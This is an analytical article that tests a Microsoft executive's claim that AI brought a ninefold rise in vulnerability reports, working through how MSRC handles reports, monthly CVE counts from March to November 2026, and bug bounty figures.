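# David Weston's claim that AI brought a ninefold rise in vulnerability reports at Microsoft

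## What is a vulnerability report, and what happens to it at Microsoft?

David Weston is a Microsoft corporate vice president for AI security. In an interview published by the Israeli news site ynet on 28 November 2026, he said that reports of flaws in Microsoft software had risen ninefold since March. A large rise in actual flaws would concern nearly everyone who uses a computer, because Microsoft makes Windows, Office and the Azure cloud service. A report, however, is a message claiming that a flaw exists. Some reports are mistaken, others repeat an earlier one, and Microsoft deliberately leaves some real flaws unfixed. Interpreting the ninefold figure therefore requires knowing what Microsoft does with reports after they arrive.

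### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to break its security. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* uses a more formal definition from MITRE, the American nonprofit that maintains the public database of such flaws. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that, when exploited, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means an attacker can read secret information, change information that should stay the same, or stop the system from working. A bug that allows none of these, such as a misspelled menu item, is not a vulnerability.

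An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Researchers often attach a small demonstration, called a proof of concept, to show that the flaw is real. A proof of concept may still need much more work to become a dependable attack tool. Microsoft's *MSRC Glossary* describes a scale from "unproven", where an exploit exists only in theory, to "high", where exploit code circulates widely and attackers are using it.

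"Zero-day" strictly means a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Microsoft also uses the term for a flaw made public before the fix, whether or not anyone has exploited it. According to Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), the October 2026 fixes included one of each kind: a Windows Shell flaw that attackers had already exploited, and a .NET Framework flaw that was public but had no confirmed attacks.

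A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of confirmed vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability in the catalogue gets one entry, identified by a year and a serial number. CVE-2026-124194, for instance, is a flaw in the email program Outlook. Microsoft is one of many organisations that assign these identifiers, so the number of Microsoft CVEs in a given month depends partly on its own decisions about what deserves an entry.

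Last, a bug bounty is a payment to an outside researcher for a valid report.

### Why reports start out private

Under Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, someone who finds a flaw in Windows is supposed to report it privately to Microsoft, directly or through a go-between such as a national computer emergency team, and keep the details private while Microsoft prepares and tests a fix. If attacks begin before the fix is ready, the two sides are supposed to work together on an early public warning. The private period typically lasts 90 days, and in exchange the finder usually gets public credit and money, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*.

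This depends on goodwill, which does not always last. Microsoft's May statement, *A shared responsibility* (2026), named six vulnerabilities whose details had been made public without warning to the company, and complained of "unnecessary risk" to customers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researcher who disclosed them, known as Chaotic Eclipse, blamed a breakdown in Microsoft's handling of the process. Microsoft's statement does not address that complaint.

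AI is now shortening the quiet period. Since 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, had given makers 90 days to produce a fix and another 30 for it to reach users. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that the team will publish details 90 days after its report, whether or not a fix exists. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

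Two arguments support the change. Secrecy protects users only while nobody else finds the same flaw, and large language models make a second discovery more likely. The models also let attackers work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so withholding the details for another month after the fix achieves very little. Silvanovich fairly presents software makers' objections. A harsh deadline could push engineers to fix Project Zero's findings ahead of worse flaws from other finders, and makers who know they will miss it may stop trying. The gradual schedule is a concession to those worries. Three days later, the AI company Anthropic cut its own 90-day window to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

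Because vulnerabilities are reported to Microsoft privately, outsiders who want to check Weston's figure have to rely on the company for the number of reports it received. They can count the CVEs that Microsoft publishes, but not the reports themselves.

### From submission to public entry

Vulnerability reports go to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles thousands a year. Microsoft's *Strengthening secure software at global scale* counts reports from the company's own engineers as well as those from independent researchers. Both kinds go through the same checks, according to Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026).

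An outside researcher who believes they have found a flaw in Windows starts by filling in a form in an online portal, according to Microsoft's guidance to researchers. Each flaw needs its own report, with enough evidence for Microsoft's staff to see the problem for themselves. Under rules that Microsoft (2026) announced and put into effect on 20 October 2026, an incomplete report can earn a smaller bounty.

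MSRC staff then triage the reports, sorting them by whether they are real and how urgent they are. They typically check within two US business days whether a report describes a security vulnerability. If it doesn't, they close it, which makes this the first stage where a report can drop out. If it describes a vulnerability that meets Microsoft's criteria for a fix, it gets a case number and a case manager.

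Next the staff try to reproduce the problem. This takes from a few days to two weeks, depending on how complicated the flaw is and how well the researcher described it. If the report is vague, the case manager has to write back for details and sometimes cannot proceed without them. Microsoft asks researchers to reply within three business days. Staff may also find that the report needs the same fix as one they already have. They mark it as a duplicate but continue processing it, and the second finder still gets public thanks.

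Having reproduced the flaw, MSRC rates its severity. For Windows it uses a published list of criteria that it calls the bug bar, with four grades:

- **Critical:** on a personal computer, Microsoft reserves this for flaws that could spread by themselves across a network, or that let an attacker take over during ordinary use without any warning appearing.
- **Important:** the takeover requires the user to click past a warning or take some unusual step. A way around BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, also belongs here.
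- **Moderate:** a Word document that crashes the whole machine when someone opens it is one of Microsoft's examples.
- **Low:** a picture that crashes only the photo viewer.

A flaw's severity rating depends as much on who can carry out the attack as on what the attack does. Microsoft rates a server flaw critical if it lets an anonymous attacker run code remotely, but only important if the attacker must log in first.

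Most of what happens next depends on the rating. Critical and important cases go to the engineers who maintain the product. Under Microsoft's stated process, low and moderate cases don't, and neither do reports of behaviour that Microsoft intended or anything else it has decided not to fix. The portal then shows the case as "Complete", even though the flaw may still be in the product. Microsoft may reconsider the flaw when it develops a later version. Until then, attackers can find it as easily as before. As Silvanovich points out, a low rating reflects how much damage a flaw could do, not whether someone will discover it.

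There are exceptions to the rule. Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* lists 63 Microsoft flaws in that month's release as critical, 1,029 as important and one as moderate. The moderate one was the Outlook flaw mentioned above. It was the only one that attackers were known to be using, which is presumably why Microsoft fixed it. This was the third month running in which the flaw under attack was rated below critical, so severity is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will exploit.

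A lower bar would also raise the monthly totals, because Microsoft would fix more of the same flaws. In May 2026 Microsoft said it was not changing the bar or its criteria for requiring a fix, though it would keep both under review.

For cases that get this far, writing the fix is usually the longest stage, though Microsoft doesn't say how long it typically takes. While the engineers work on it, the bounty team decides whether to pay the researcher.

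A finished fix then usually waits for Patch Tuesday, the second Tuesday of the month, when Microsoft releases its regular security updates. Patch Tuesdays are four or five weeks apart, so a fix that just misses one can wait over a month. Microsoft releases emergency fixes sooner. On 25 October 2026, for example, it released a fix for a flaw in the code that .NET uses to handle a common compression format. A proof of concept was already public, although Help Net Security knew of no attacks. Microsoft can fix its cloud services at any time because it runs the servers, and customers often don't need to do anything.

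Microsoft publishes the CVE entry when it releases the fix. *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026) shows roughly what outsiders can see: the affected product, the CVE number, a severity score on a separate industry scale from 0 to 10, an assessment of how exploitable the flaw is, and pointers to any workarounds. The researcher is then free to discuss the flaw publicly.

### Four different counts

The "number of vulnerabilities" can therefore mean at least four things: reports received, valid reports, CVEs Microsoft published, or flaws attackers exploited. The table uses invented figures, not Microsoft's, to show how much these counts can differ.

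| Stage (invented example) | Number left | What happened to the others |
|---|---:|---|
| Reports received | 100 | |
| Valid reports | 60 | 30 described no vulnerability; staff could not reproduce 10 |
| Separate flaws | 35 | 25 reports repeated a flaw already on the list |
| Flaws Microsoft decides to fix | 20 | 15 rated low or moderate |
| CVEs published | 15 | 5 were in online services and got no CVE |
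| Flaws exploited | 0 or 1 | Nobody is known to have attacked with the rest |

The number falls from 20 to 15 because a valid report doesn't always add to the CVE total. Microsoft tells researchers that a fix may lead to either a CVE or an "Online Services Acknowledgment", a public thank-you for reporting a flaw in a cloud service.

If the number of reports rises ninefold to 900 and the mix stays the same, they yield 135 CVEs. If the extra 800 are all mistakes and repeats, the total is still 15. Microsoft can therefore receive nine times as many reports without learning of any more flaws.

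Duplicate reports are a serious possibility, because people who use similar AI models to search the same code will tend to find the same things. Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts the number of duplicates in the company's own bounty programme at 15 times the 2023 level. That figure is a count of duplicates, not their share of all reports, so it cannot simply be applied to Microsoft. It does show how quickly the number of reports can grow without a matching growth in flaws.

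The CVE total can also rise without any reports from outsiders. In May 2026 Microsoft said that its staff had found a larger share of that month's flaws than in earlier months, many of them with AI. What Weston's ninefold figure measures depends heavily on whether it includes such finds.

The widest gap is between flaws that have a CVE and flaws that attackers use. The latter are usually counted with the KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited that the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives figures from Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, who counted about 95,000 new CVEs from all software makers and 217 additions to the KEV catalog in 2026 by November. That is roughly one addition for every 440 CVEs. The ratio is rough because CISA can list only the attacks it knows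 about and sometimes adds a flaw years after it received its CVE.

The counts also differ in timing. A flaw reported in March might get its CVE in June, and the first known attack on it might come in the autumn or never, so the totals for any single month largely cover different flaws.

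## What exactly did Weston say?

Weston has worked at Microsoft since Windows 7, released in 2009, and has spent much of his career on Windows security. Microsoft's *David DWIZZZLE Weston*, a conference biography, says he led security research for Defender, the company's antivirus software, and then took charge of security engineering for Windows, the Xbox console and the operating system beneath Azure. LABScon's *David Weston* (2024) adds that he started Microsoft's first red team, a group of employees who play the attacker to find weaknesses before real attackers do. In August 2025 he was still writing for Microsoft's Windows blog, as corporate vice president for enterprise and operating-system security.

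His current job in AI security is newer, and its name varies. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) gave his title as corporate vice president of "Agentic Security" (agentic AI is software that carries out tasks by itself). Neither biography lists MSRC among the teams he has run, so colleagues probably compiled the ninefold figure and he passed it on.

### The November interview

Raphael Kahan conducted the interview, which ynet published in Hebrew. The English here is our translation. Weston probably spoke in English, in which case his words have been translated twice, and no argument should rest on any single word.

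Kahan asked what AI had changed in security. Weston answered that attackers were getting the same jump in productivity from AI as software developers, and that Microsoft had clear data to support this. He then made four statements, one after another:

1. Since March, when advanced cyber capabilities began to appear in frontier models (the most capable AI models of the moment), Microsoft has seen "on average a ninefold jump" in the number of reports reaching MSRC about vulnerabilities in its software.
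2. Companies such as Apple and Google have recorded similar trends.
3. The volume of vulnerabilities being discovered today is five to nine times what it was at the start of the year.
4. Microsoft does not expect the trend to change in the short term.

The Hebrew phrase in the first statement means nine times as many, and it refers to reports.

Weston presented the third statement, which is about vulnerabilities, as a conclusion from the first two. It doesn't follow from them, because he did not say whether the share of mistaken and duplicate reports had stayed the same. The starting point also changes from March to the start of the year. Weston didn't explain the range of five to nine either. It may cover several companies, with Microsoft at the top, but he gave no figures for Apple or Google.

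"Trend" in the fourth statement could mean that the number of reports will keep climbing or that it will stay at its new high. The difference matters a lot to the people who have to read the reports.

ynet's introduction to the interview has another version: a jump of "up to ninefold" in the discovery of vulnerabilities. "Up to" makes nine the ceiling, whereas Weston's "on average" puts it in the middle, with some months or products presumably higher. The introduction also speaks of discovery instead of reports. It looks like a compression of the third statement, and Weston's own answer is the better guide to what he meant.

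Weston offered the figure as evidence that attackers have become faster, but the people who send reports to MSRC are, almost by definition, not attacking anyone with what they found. More reports show that flaws have become easier to find, or at least easier to write reports about. Attackers can use similar AI models and may well have gained as much, but the number of reports doesn't measure that.

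### The same number in August

Weston had used the figure before, in a keynote on 5 August 2026 at Black Hat USA, a large annual security conference in Las Vegas. In the talk, titled "The End of Rare: Defending When Offense Is Cheap", he argued that defenders have built everything on the assumption that flaws are rare and hard to find. Networks, encryption and the barriers between customers in a cloud service are supposed to hold for that reason, which is why most intruders have gone around them by stealing passwords or tricking employees. "It's no longer rare," he said, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026).

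Weston cited the ninefold figure as part of his evidence. IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026) quotes him as saying Microsoft was seeing "nine times the vulnerability volume that we were in March". He continued, "We don't know if this curve is going to hold true." He added that if it changed, "we're in deep trouble" wherever people presume vulnerabilities are scarce. This makes sense only if he meant a change for the worse.

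"Vulnerability volume" is vague, but CIO Dive reported from the same speech that the number of CVEs MSRC processes each month had risen to about nine times the March volume, and that the increase was heavily correlated with growing use of AI. So the figure apparently described confirmed vulnerabilities in August, whereas in November it described incoming reports.

| Occasion | What has risen | Multiple | Compared with |
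|---|---|---:|---|
| Keynote, 5 August, as quoted by IANS | "Vulnerability volume" | 9 | March |
| Keynote, 5 August, as reported by CIO Dive | CVEs processed per month | About 9 | March |
| Interview, 28 November, first statement | Reports reaching MSRC | 9 "on average" | "Since March" |
| Interview, 28 November, third statement | Vulnerabilities discovered | 5 to 9 | Start of the year |
| Introduction by ynet, 28 November | Discovery of vulnerabilities | Up to 9 | Not given |

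A second number in the keynote makes this harder to explain. According to CIO Dive, Weston said that the number of vulnerabilities MSRC was processing and patching doubled every six weeks. *Why Comms Teams Should Pay Attention to Black Hat's AI Security Keynote* (2026), by the public relations agency Bospar, similarly reports that Microsoft's vulnerability counts were doubling roughly every six weeks.

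For August, the ninefold figure is consistent with reports doubling every six weeks. The keynote came about 18 weeks after the end of March, enough time for three doublings, or eight times the starting level. Counting from the middle of March gives between ten and eleven times.

At that pace, the number of vulnerability reports at Microsoft would have multiplied by between six and seven in the 16 weeks or so from August to late November. It would then have been about 60 times its March level, which doesn't match the ninefold rise Weston described.

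One possibility is that the monthly number rose to about nine times the March level in the summer and then stayed near it, which would fit the phrase "on average". This could happen with CVEs because MSRC's limited staff can process only so many cases. That limit doesn't apply to reports, since people can keep sending them however long the queue gets.

Or Weston may have repeated a number he had been using since the summer. This is perhaps the most likely explanation, since speakers often do this. In that case the November figure doesn't reflect any change during the autumn, and the real multiple on the day of the interview could have been higher or lower.

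Conceivably, both statements are exact, and it is a coincidence that CVEs in August and reports in November were each nine times their March level. But CVEs lag behind reports, so a ninefold rise in CVEs by August would normally require a similar rise in reports by early summer. Reports would then have had to level off between early summer and November, unless the share that proved valid changed a good deal.

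Finally, the difference between reports and vulnerabilities may come from translation. A loose phrase like "vulnerability volume" could easily become either one in Hebrew.

These explanations differ on what happened in the autumn, but all are compatible with a large rise between March and August. A multiple of nine in late November is incompatible with an unbroken doubling every six weeks since March, at least if both refer to the same count. Weston's confidence also changed. In August he didn't know whether the curve would hold, and in November he expected no early change, without saying what had happened to the curve.

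### What he left out

Weston never gave the number of reports that Microsoft received in March. If it was 200, a ninefold rise would mean 1,800 reports, which a larger team could handle. If it was 2,000, the rise would mean 18,000, which might require a different way of working. A single month is also an unreliable baseline. If March was a fifth below normal, nine times March is only about seven times a normal month.

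Weston didn't define the average. Suppose 100 reports arrived in March and an average of 900 a month from April to November. November had 900 if the number jumped in April and then stayed flat, but about 1,500 if it rose by the same amount every month. Both are "on average ninefold since March", but in the second case the people doing triage have two-thirds more work in November than a ninefold rise would imply. He could also have meant an average across products, or one that smooths out noisy weeks.

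Weston also didn't say how many of the reports came from outsiders and how many from Microsoft's own staff. Straight after the four statements, he said that Microsoft saw "a clear parallel" in its internal efforts, and introduced MDASH, its own system of AI agents that searches source code for vulnerabilities. The word "parallel" suggests that he was treating those efforts as separate and had outsiders' reports in mind. If the ninefold figure does include MDASH's finds, part of the rise reflects Microsoft's decision to search its own code harder, and that part is weaker evidence of what everyone else can now do.

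Weston also did not say how many of the reports proved valid. The August version of the claim partly avoids this problem because it counts CVEs, but it is unclear whether "processed" means published. MSRC can work on a case for months before it publishes the CVE, so the number of cases it is working on could rise well before the number of published CVEs does.

### The claim about attack tools

Weston's other main claim is that AI has changed how attackers work. State-backed hacking groups, he told ynet, used to operate like ordinary software teams. They came into the office, wrote code and reused the attack tools they had invested in, which defenders learned to recognise. Now that AI has made writing software faster and more flexible, he said, attackers can produce a dedicated set of tools for each target, and systems that detect familiar patterns are no longer enough.

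He added that finding vulnerabilities and turning them into working attacks had become easier and significantly cheaper. He said this was based on data but gave no prices in that answer. The claim is about what attackers can do, and he did not estimate how many are doing it.

### What Microsoft is selling

Kahan next asked how Microsoft was responding, and Weston described Microsoft Perception, a system of AI agents in three groups: red agents simulate attacks on a customer's network, blue agents investigate alerts, and green agents repair what the others find. Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Latest Security Play* that its worldwide preview began on 3 August, two days before the keynote, for business customers who were already testing MDASH. The full launch came on 17 November at Ignite, Microsoft's conference, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity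 push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*. The interview appeared eleven days later.

Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, listed four blue agents and one agent that scouts for weaknesses as generally available, and other parts of Perception as still in preview. Microsoft charges for Perception by usage, so customers usually pay more when their agents have more to investigate.

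At the launch, Microsoft also cited a rise in flaws (CVEs) across all software makers, from roughly 40,000 in 2024 to more than 96,000 in 2026, Business Standard reported. That is much less than a ninefold increase, although it compares whole years and covers far more than Microsoft's products.

Microsoft therefore earns money from the worry that Weston's figures create, so he is not a neutral witness. That is a reason to want the underlying numbers, but hardly one to assume he made them up. A ninefold rise in reported flaws is awkward for the software's maker to advertise, even if mentioning Apple and Google makes it less so. He was also fairly restrained about the product. He told ynet that agents could realistically match human investigators 95% to 99% of the time on cases drawn from past incidents, but that entirely new attacks might be harder for them. He would not argue for replacing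 experienced analysts, and when Kahan asked whether defenders had now caught up with attackers, he said they had only the opportunity to do so.

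## Do Microsoft's published fixes show a ninefold rise?

Microsoft doesn't appear to publish a monthly count of the vulnerability reports it receives. In May 2026 it wrote only that the volume had been climbing for several years. The best public substitute is the number of CVEs that Microsoft fixes each month. That number has risen greatly since March, and by November the rise was well above ninefold. It is harder to tell whether reports rose by the same amount.

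### The monthly totals

The counts below come from the security news site BleepingComputer, as the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reproduced them on 11 November. The last column shows each 2026 figure divided by March's count of 83.

| Month | CVEs fixed, 2025 | CVEs fixed, 2026 | Multiple of March 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 159 | 112 | 1.3 |
| February | 63 | 59 | 0.7 |
| March | 57 | 83 | 1.0 |
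| April | 126 | 165 | 2.0 |
| May | 78 | 137 | 1.7 |
| June | 66 | 206 | 2.5 |
| July | 130 | 622 | 7.5 |
| August | 111 | 421 | 5.1 |
| September | 86 | 974 | 11.7 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 | 17.0 |
| November | 63 | 1,235 | 14.9 |
| **January to November** | **1,111** | **5,425** | |

ITHome gives the 2026 total as 5,155, but the eleven months add up to 5,425. The smaller number may come from mixing two sets of counts. BleepingComputer also has a lower series, which leaves out fixes that Microsoft released before Patch Tuesday. Using that series for January to August, and leaving browser flaws out of November, gives 5,186, which is close to ITHome's total but 31 higher. Krebs on Security also puts the year's total at just over 5,100.

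In December 2025 Microsoft fixed another 56 flaws. WinCert's *Microsoft ends 2025 with Major Patch Tuesday cleanup* (2025) puts the year's total at 1,139, while adding the 56 to BleepingComputer's counts for the other months gives 1,167. The busiest year before 2026 was 2020, with 1,261 fixes by the security company Tenable's count, as reported by Krebs on Security (2026). Microsoft fixed more flaws than that in October 2026 alone.

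### Choosing the months to compare

Microsoft fixed about 15 times as many flaws in November as in March, and about 5 times as many in August. From April to November it fixed an average of 646 a month, or 7.8 times the March figure. This is the closest match to Weston's phrase "on average", and it is a little short of nine. Starting the average in May gives 8.6 times the March figure, and starting in June gives 9.8, so a small change in the period can produce his number.

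The starting point matters too:

| Compared with | July | August | April–November average | November |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2026 (83) | 7.5 | 5.1 | 7.8 | 14.9 |
| Average for January–March 2026 (85) | 7.3 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 14.6 |
| January 2026 (112) | 5.6 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| Average for January–November 2025 (101) | 6.2 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 12.2 |

March was a typical month for early 2026, so using it as the baseline didn't inflate Weston's figure. Comparing November with the same month a year earlier gives a larger increase, almost twentyfold, but mostly because November 2025 was unusually quiet.

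Weston's other range is five to nine times the level at the start of the year. Compared with January, the April–November average is within that range, and November's total is above it.

His August claim is harder to judge. When he first claimed a ninefold rise, in his keynote on 5 August, the latest Patch Tuesday was July's, at 7.5 times the March level. The August release came six days later and was only about 5 times the March level. Published fixes didn't reach nine times that level until September. But according to CIO Dive, he was talking about the CVEs that MSRC was processing. Some of those were presumably flaws that Microsoft fixed in September, so he may have been right about the number being processed.

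The published totals also fit his statement that the number was doubling every six weeks, at least up to the summer. The total grew 7.5-fold in the 18 weeks between the March and July Patch Tuesdays, which means it doubled every 6.2 weeks. In the 17 weeks from July to November, it doubled only once. If it had kept growing at the earlier pace, Microsoft would have fixed more than 4,000 flaws in November.

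Still, the number of fixes kept rising after the summer, averaging about 1,200 a month from September to November, nearly twice July's total. If reports rose similarly, a multiple of nine that was roughly right in August would have been too low by the time of the ynet interview.

### Why the counters disagree

Dustin Childs reviews each month's fixes for the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to software makers. In *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, Childs (2026) counted about 1,090 new CVEs, called the overall count "a bit confusing" and asked whether the exact number still mattered. Others counted up to 1,240.

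Most of the November gap comes from Edge, Microsoft's browser. Edge uses Chromium, an open-source browser engine that Google leads. When Google fixes a flaw in Chromium, Microsoft passes the fix on to Edge users and may republish Google's CVE alongside its own. BleepingComputer's count is 1,235 with 142 Edge flaws included, or 1,093 without them. Splashtop gives Microsoft's own total as 1,094, plus 165 republished entries, and notes that Microsoft's severity ratings cover only 1,093. Lambert (2026), in *For November, Patch Tuesday means a to-do list that starts with Outlook*, reached 1,240 by adding the 165 to the 1,094 and leaving out 19 Azure and open-source entries.

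For testing Weston's claim, 1,093 is the better figure for November, because people who find flaws in Chromium generally report them to Google. It also allows a fairer comparison with October, because BleepingComputer seems to have left republished entries out of its October total but included them in November's. Its October total was 1,411, almost the same as Splashtop's 1,413, which excludes those entries. If they are left out of November's total too, fixes fell by 23% between the two months instead of 12%, and November was 13 times March instead of 15.

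Counting CVEs republished from Chromium could raise July's total by more than two thirds. Microsoft's own table, which Mynavi News' *Microsoft、2026年7月の月例更新* (2026) reproduced, has 622 CVEs, including 416 in Windows, 82 in Office and 46 in Edge. Splashtop's *July 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) lists another 428 republished from Chromium, which would bring the total to 1,050.

Including browser flaws also makes the multiple vary more from month to month. *The Flood Has a Name Now* (Hibbert, 2026), a monthly analysis by the security company Brinqa, counted roughly 21 browser flaws in March and 468 in July. Adding them to its other counts of 79 and 570 gives a tenfold rise. For August, *The New Normal Gets a Number* (Hibbert, 2026) counted no browser flaws and 400 others, only four times the March total. The release schedule for browser fixes depends on Google, so these swings are weak evidence about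 Microsoft.

Counts also differ because some counters leave out cloud fixes and anything else that Microsoft releases before Patch Tuesday. That is why BleepingComputer reported 570 flaws on July's Patch Tuesday, compared with Microsoft's 622. For August, Hibbert lists counts of 398, 400, 418 and 421. Tenable's count, 398, is the lowest partly because it leaves out two flaws whose CVE numbers came from MITRE.

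Sophos' *A heap of overflow in August's Patch Tuesday haul* (2026) identified 20 August flaws that fell outside Patch Tuesday. Their severity scores averaged 9.3 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for the rest. Leaving them out hardly changes the August total, but it probably explains why some counts include 62 critical flaws and others only 42. Even BleepingComputer's larger November count omits 108 earlier fixes: 82 in Mariner, Microsoft's version of Linux, 25 in Edge and one in its Entra identity service.

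Small differences like this have occurred before. Sophos' *November Patch Tuesday does its chores* (2025) explained that November's count could be 63 or 61, because Microsoft had released two of the fixes in October without mentioning them.

Microsoft then made counting harder. In June it stopped listing Chromium flaws one by one in its Security Update Guide, as SiliconANGLE reported. In July it did the same with its own flaws, according to Barnett's *Microsoft’s July Patch Tuesday reveals 622 vulnerabilities* (2026). Instead, it published a table of totals by product family and a short list of notable CVEs, in which it mistakenly entered one exploited flaw twice and left out another. The Record's *Microsoft’s massive Patch Tuesday releases continue as AI reshapes bug discovery* (2026) notes that outsiders must piece the full list together from other Microsoft data feeds. Different methods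 of doing this produced July totals from 569 to 622.

News reports add to the confusion by calling each CVE a "patch", when Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update. According to TechInformed (2026), Microsoft's September release notes listed 723 Windows flaws but only 32 cumulative updates for different versions of Windows. A single update covered 62 flaws in Microsoft's SQL database software.

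The exact number matters little for Weston's claim. Counts for March also vary, from Hibbert's 79 to the 84 in Petri's *Microsoft’s March 2026 Patch Tuesday Updates Fix 8 Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026). Dividing the lowest November count by the highest March count gives 13, and dividing the highest November count by the lowest March count gives about 16. Using August instead of November changes the ratio far more.

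### What kinds of flaws Microsoft is fixing

The next table breaks down three releases by severity and by what an attacker could do. The July figures are from Sophos' *July Patch Tuesday only feels endless* (2026), the August figures are also from Sophos, and the November figures are from Splashtop. Sophos counted 575 flaws in July, while Microsoft counted 622.

| | July | August | November |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
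| **All flaws counted** | **575** | **421** | **1,093** |
| Critical | 63 | 64 | 63 |
| Important | 510 | 356 | 1,029 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining more rights on a system) | 254 | 177 | 535 |
| Remote code execution (running one's own code on someone else's machine) | 143 | 110 | 296 |
| Information disclosure (reading secret data) | 102 | 86 | 156 |
| Denial of service (making a system stop working) | 35 | 12 | 46 |
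| Security feature bypass (getting around a protection) | 17 | 11 | 27 |
| Spoofing (passing off something false as genuine) | 16 | 21 | 22 |
| Tampering (changing data without permission) | 8 | 4 | 11 |

The number of critical flaws was nearly the same in July, August and November. October had somewhat more, 70 according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026) and at least 78 according to Krebs on Security. Nearly all the growth since July has therefore been in flaws rated important, whose number doubled.

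In March, Petri counted eight critical flaws. The number rose about eightfold by July and has stayed near that level, apart from October, when it was nine or ten times the March count. This rise is closer to Weston's figure than the rise in the overall total is. But eight is a small base, and if there had been ten critical flaws in March, November's 63 would be only about six times as many.

Nearly half of November's flaws allowed elevation of privilege, and another 27% allowed remote code execution. An attacker typically needs some access to the machine before using an elevation-of-privilege flaw, which helps explain why so many flaws are rated important and so few critical.

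Some types grew faster than others. Between July and November, elevation of privilege and remote code execution both roughly doubled, while spoofing and security feature bypass together rose from 33 to 49. Sophos noted in July that counts of these last two types were down, and suggested that AI may find some kinds of flaw more easily than others.

### From fixes back to reports

The number of fixes is good evidence that people are finding many more real flaws. Microsoft fixed 5,171 flaws between April and November, about 4,500 more than the 664 it would have fixed at its earlier rate of 83 a month. If it had already known about the extra flaws and had only started fixing them faster, it would have needed a backlog equal to about four years of fixes at the 2025 rate, made up almost entirely of flaws it considered important or critical. That is hard to believe, so most of the extra flaws were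 probably new discoveries.

The number of fixes doesn't show how many reports arrived, or when. Barnett, an engineer at the security company Rapid7, describes the rise in fixes as a "trailing indicator" of the rise in reports. The delay can vary. A Rapid7 researcher combined two SharePoint flaws into one attack for Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and Microsoft fixed one in July and the other in August. Zero Day Initiative's *The August 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) says that an Exchange flaw from the same contest also wasn't fixed until August. The monthly totals therefore depend partly on when engineers finish the fixes. Fixes fell by a third from July to August and then more than doubled in September, and reports seem unlikely to have done the same.

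The number of reports behind each fix can also change. Sophos found that Microsoft had credited 15 finders for a single flaw in the PowerShell scripting tool in July, and 17 for another flaw in August. In earlier years, more than half a dozen was unusual. Some of these people may have worked together, but if most reported the flaw separately, over a dozen reports produced one CVE. Other reports never lead to a CVE, so reports could have risen much faster than fixes.

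Greater capacity has the opposite effect, because a team that clears its queue faster releases more fixes for a while even when the number of new reports stays the same. Microsoft wrote in May that it had expanded its capacity to check reports. In July, it wrote on its Windows blog that automation was shortening the review and helping it handle more possible flaws.

A ninefold rise in reports could therefore be consistent with a 13-fold rise in fixes by November if the share of reports that end in a fix had grown to about one and a half times what it was in March. This is possible, particularly if the reports include vulnerabilities that Microsoft's own scanning found and staff have already checked. If the share did not rise that much, reports had probably risen more than ninefold by November, and Weston's figure was either an average over earlier months or out of date.

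## Who sends the reports, and how many describe real flaws?

Microsoft doesn't publish how many vulnerability reports come from its own engineers and AI tools, how many come from outside researchers, or how many are valid. Its published figures, mostly about bug bounties, suggest that outside researchers were sending many more valid reports by spring 2026, though probably not yet nine times as many.

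### Microsoft's own finds

Microsoft didn't give a figure for its own "greater share" of the flaws fixed in May 2026. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday on Pace to Break Annual Vulnerability Record* (2026) credits MDASH with finding 16 of the month's roughly 137 flaws, or about 12%. Microsoft's full share was presumably higher, since its engineers have other ways of finding flaws.

Microsoft's own searches probably mattered much more by July, when the number of fixes jumped from 206 to 622. According to iTnews' *Microsoft's July security patch fest brings on the 'bug apocalypse'*, the company attributed the jump to its growing use of AI to search its own code. If its own finds account for the whole increase, they made up at least two thirds of July's total. That assumption is extreme, because outsiders also found flaws. Rick de Jager, a Dutch student, was credited with finding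 one in the video game Age of Empires II.

Counting such credits across a whole release would give a better split, but it would cover only the flaws that Microsoft fixed and leave out every report it rejected.

### What the bounty figures show

The best public evidence about outside researchers is Microsoft's yearly summary of its bounty programmes. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers for 2,531 eligible reports, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). Eligible reports are those that qualify for payment, so the total excludes some valid reports.

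For the year before, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had paid $17 million to 344 researchers, and Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record 17 million in bounties over the last 12 months* gives the number of eligible reports as 1,469. The number of eligible reports therefore grew by 72% in a year. The table adds two earlier years, from ITPro's *Microsoft awarded $13.6 million in bug bounties over the last 12 months* and from SecurityWeek. The averages are calculated from the other columns.

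| July to June | Eligible reports | Researchers paid | Total paid | Average per report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020–21 | 1,261 | Over 340 | $13.6 million | $10,800 |
| 2023–24 | Over 1,300 | 343 | $16.6 million | Up to $12,800 |
| 2024–25 | 1,469 | 344 | $17 million | $11,600 |
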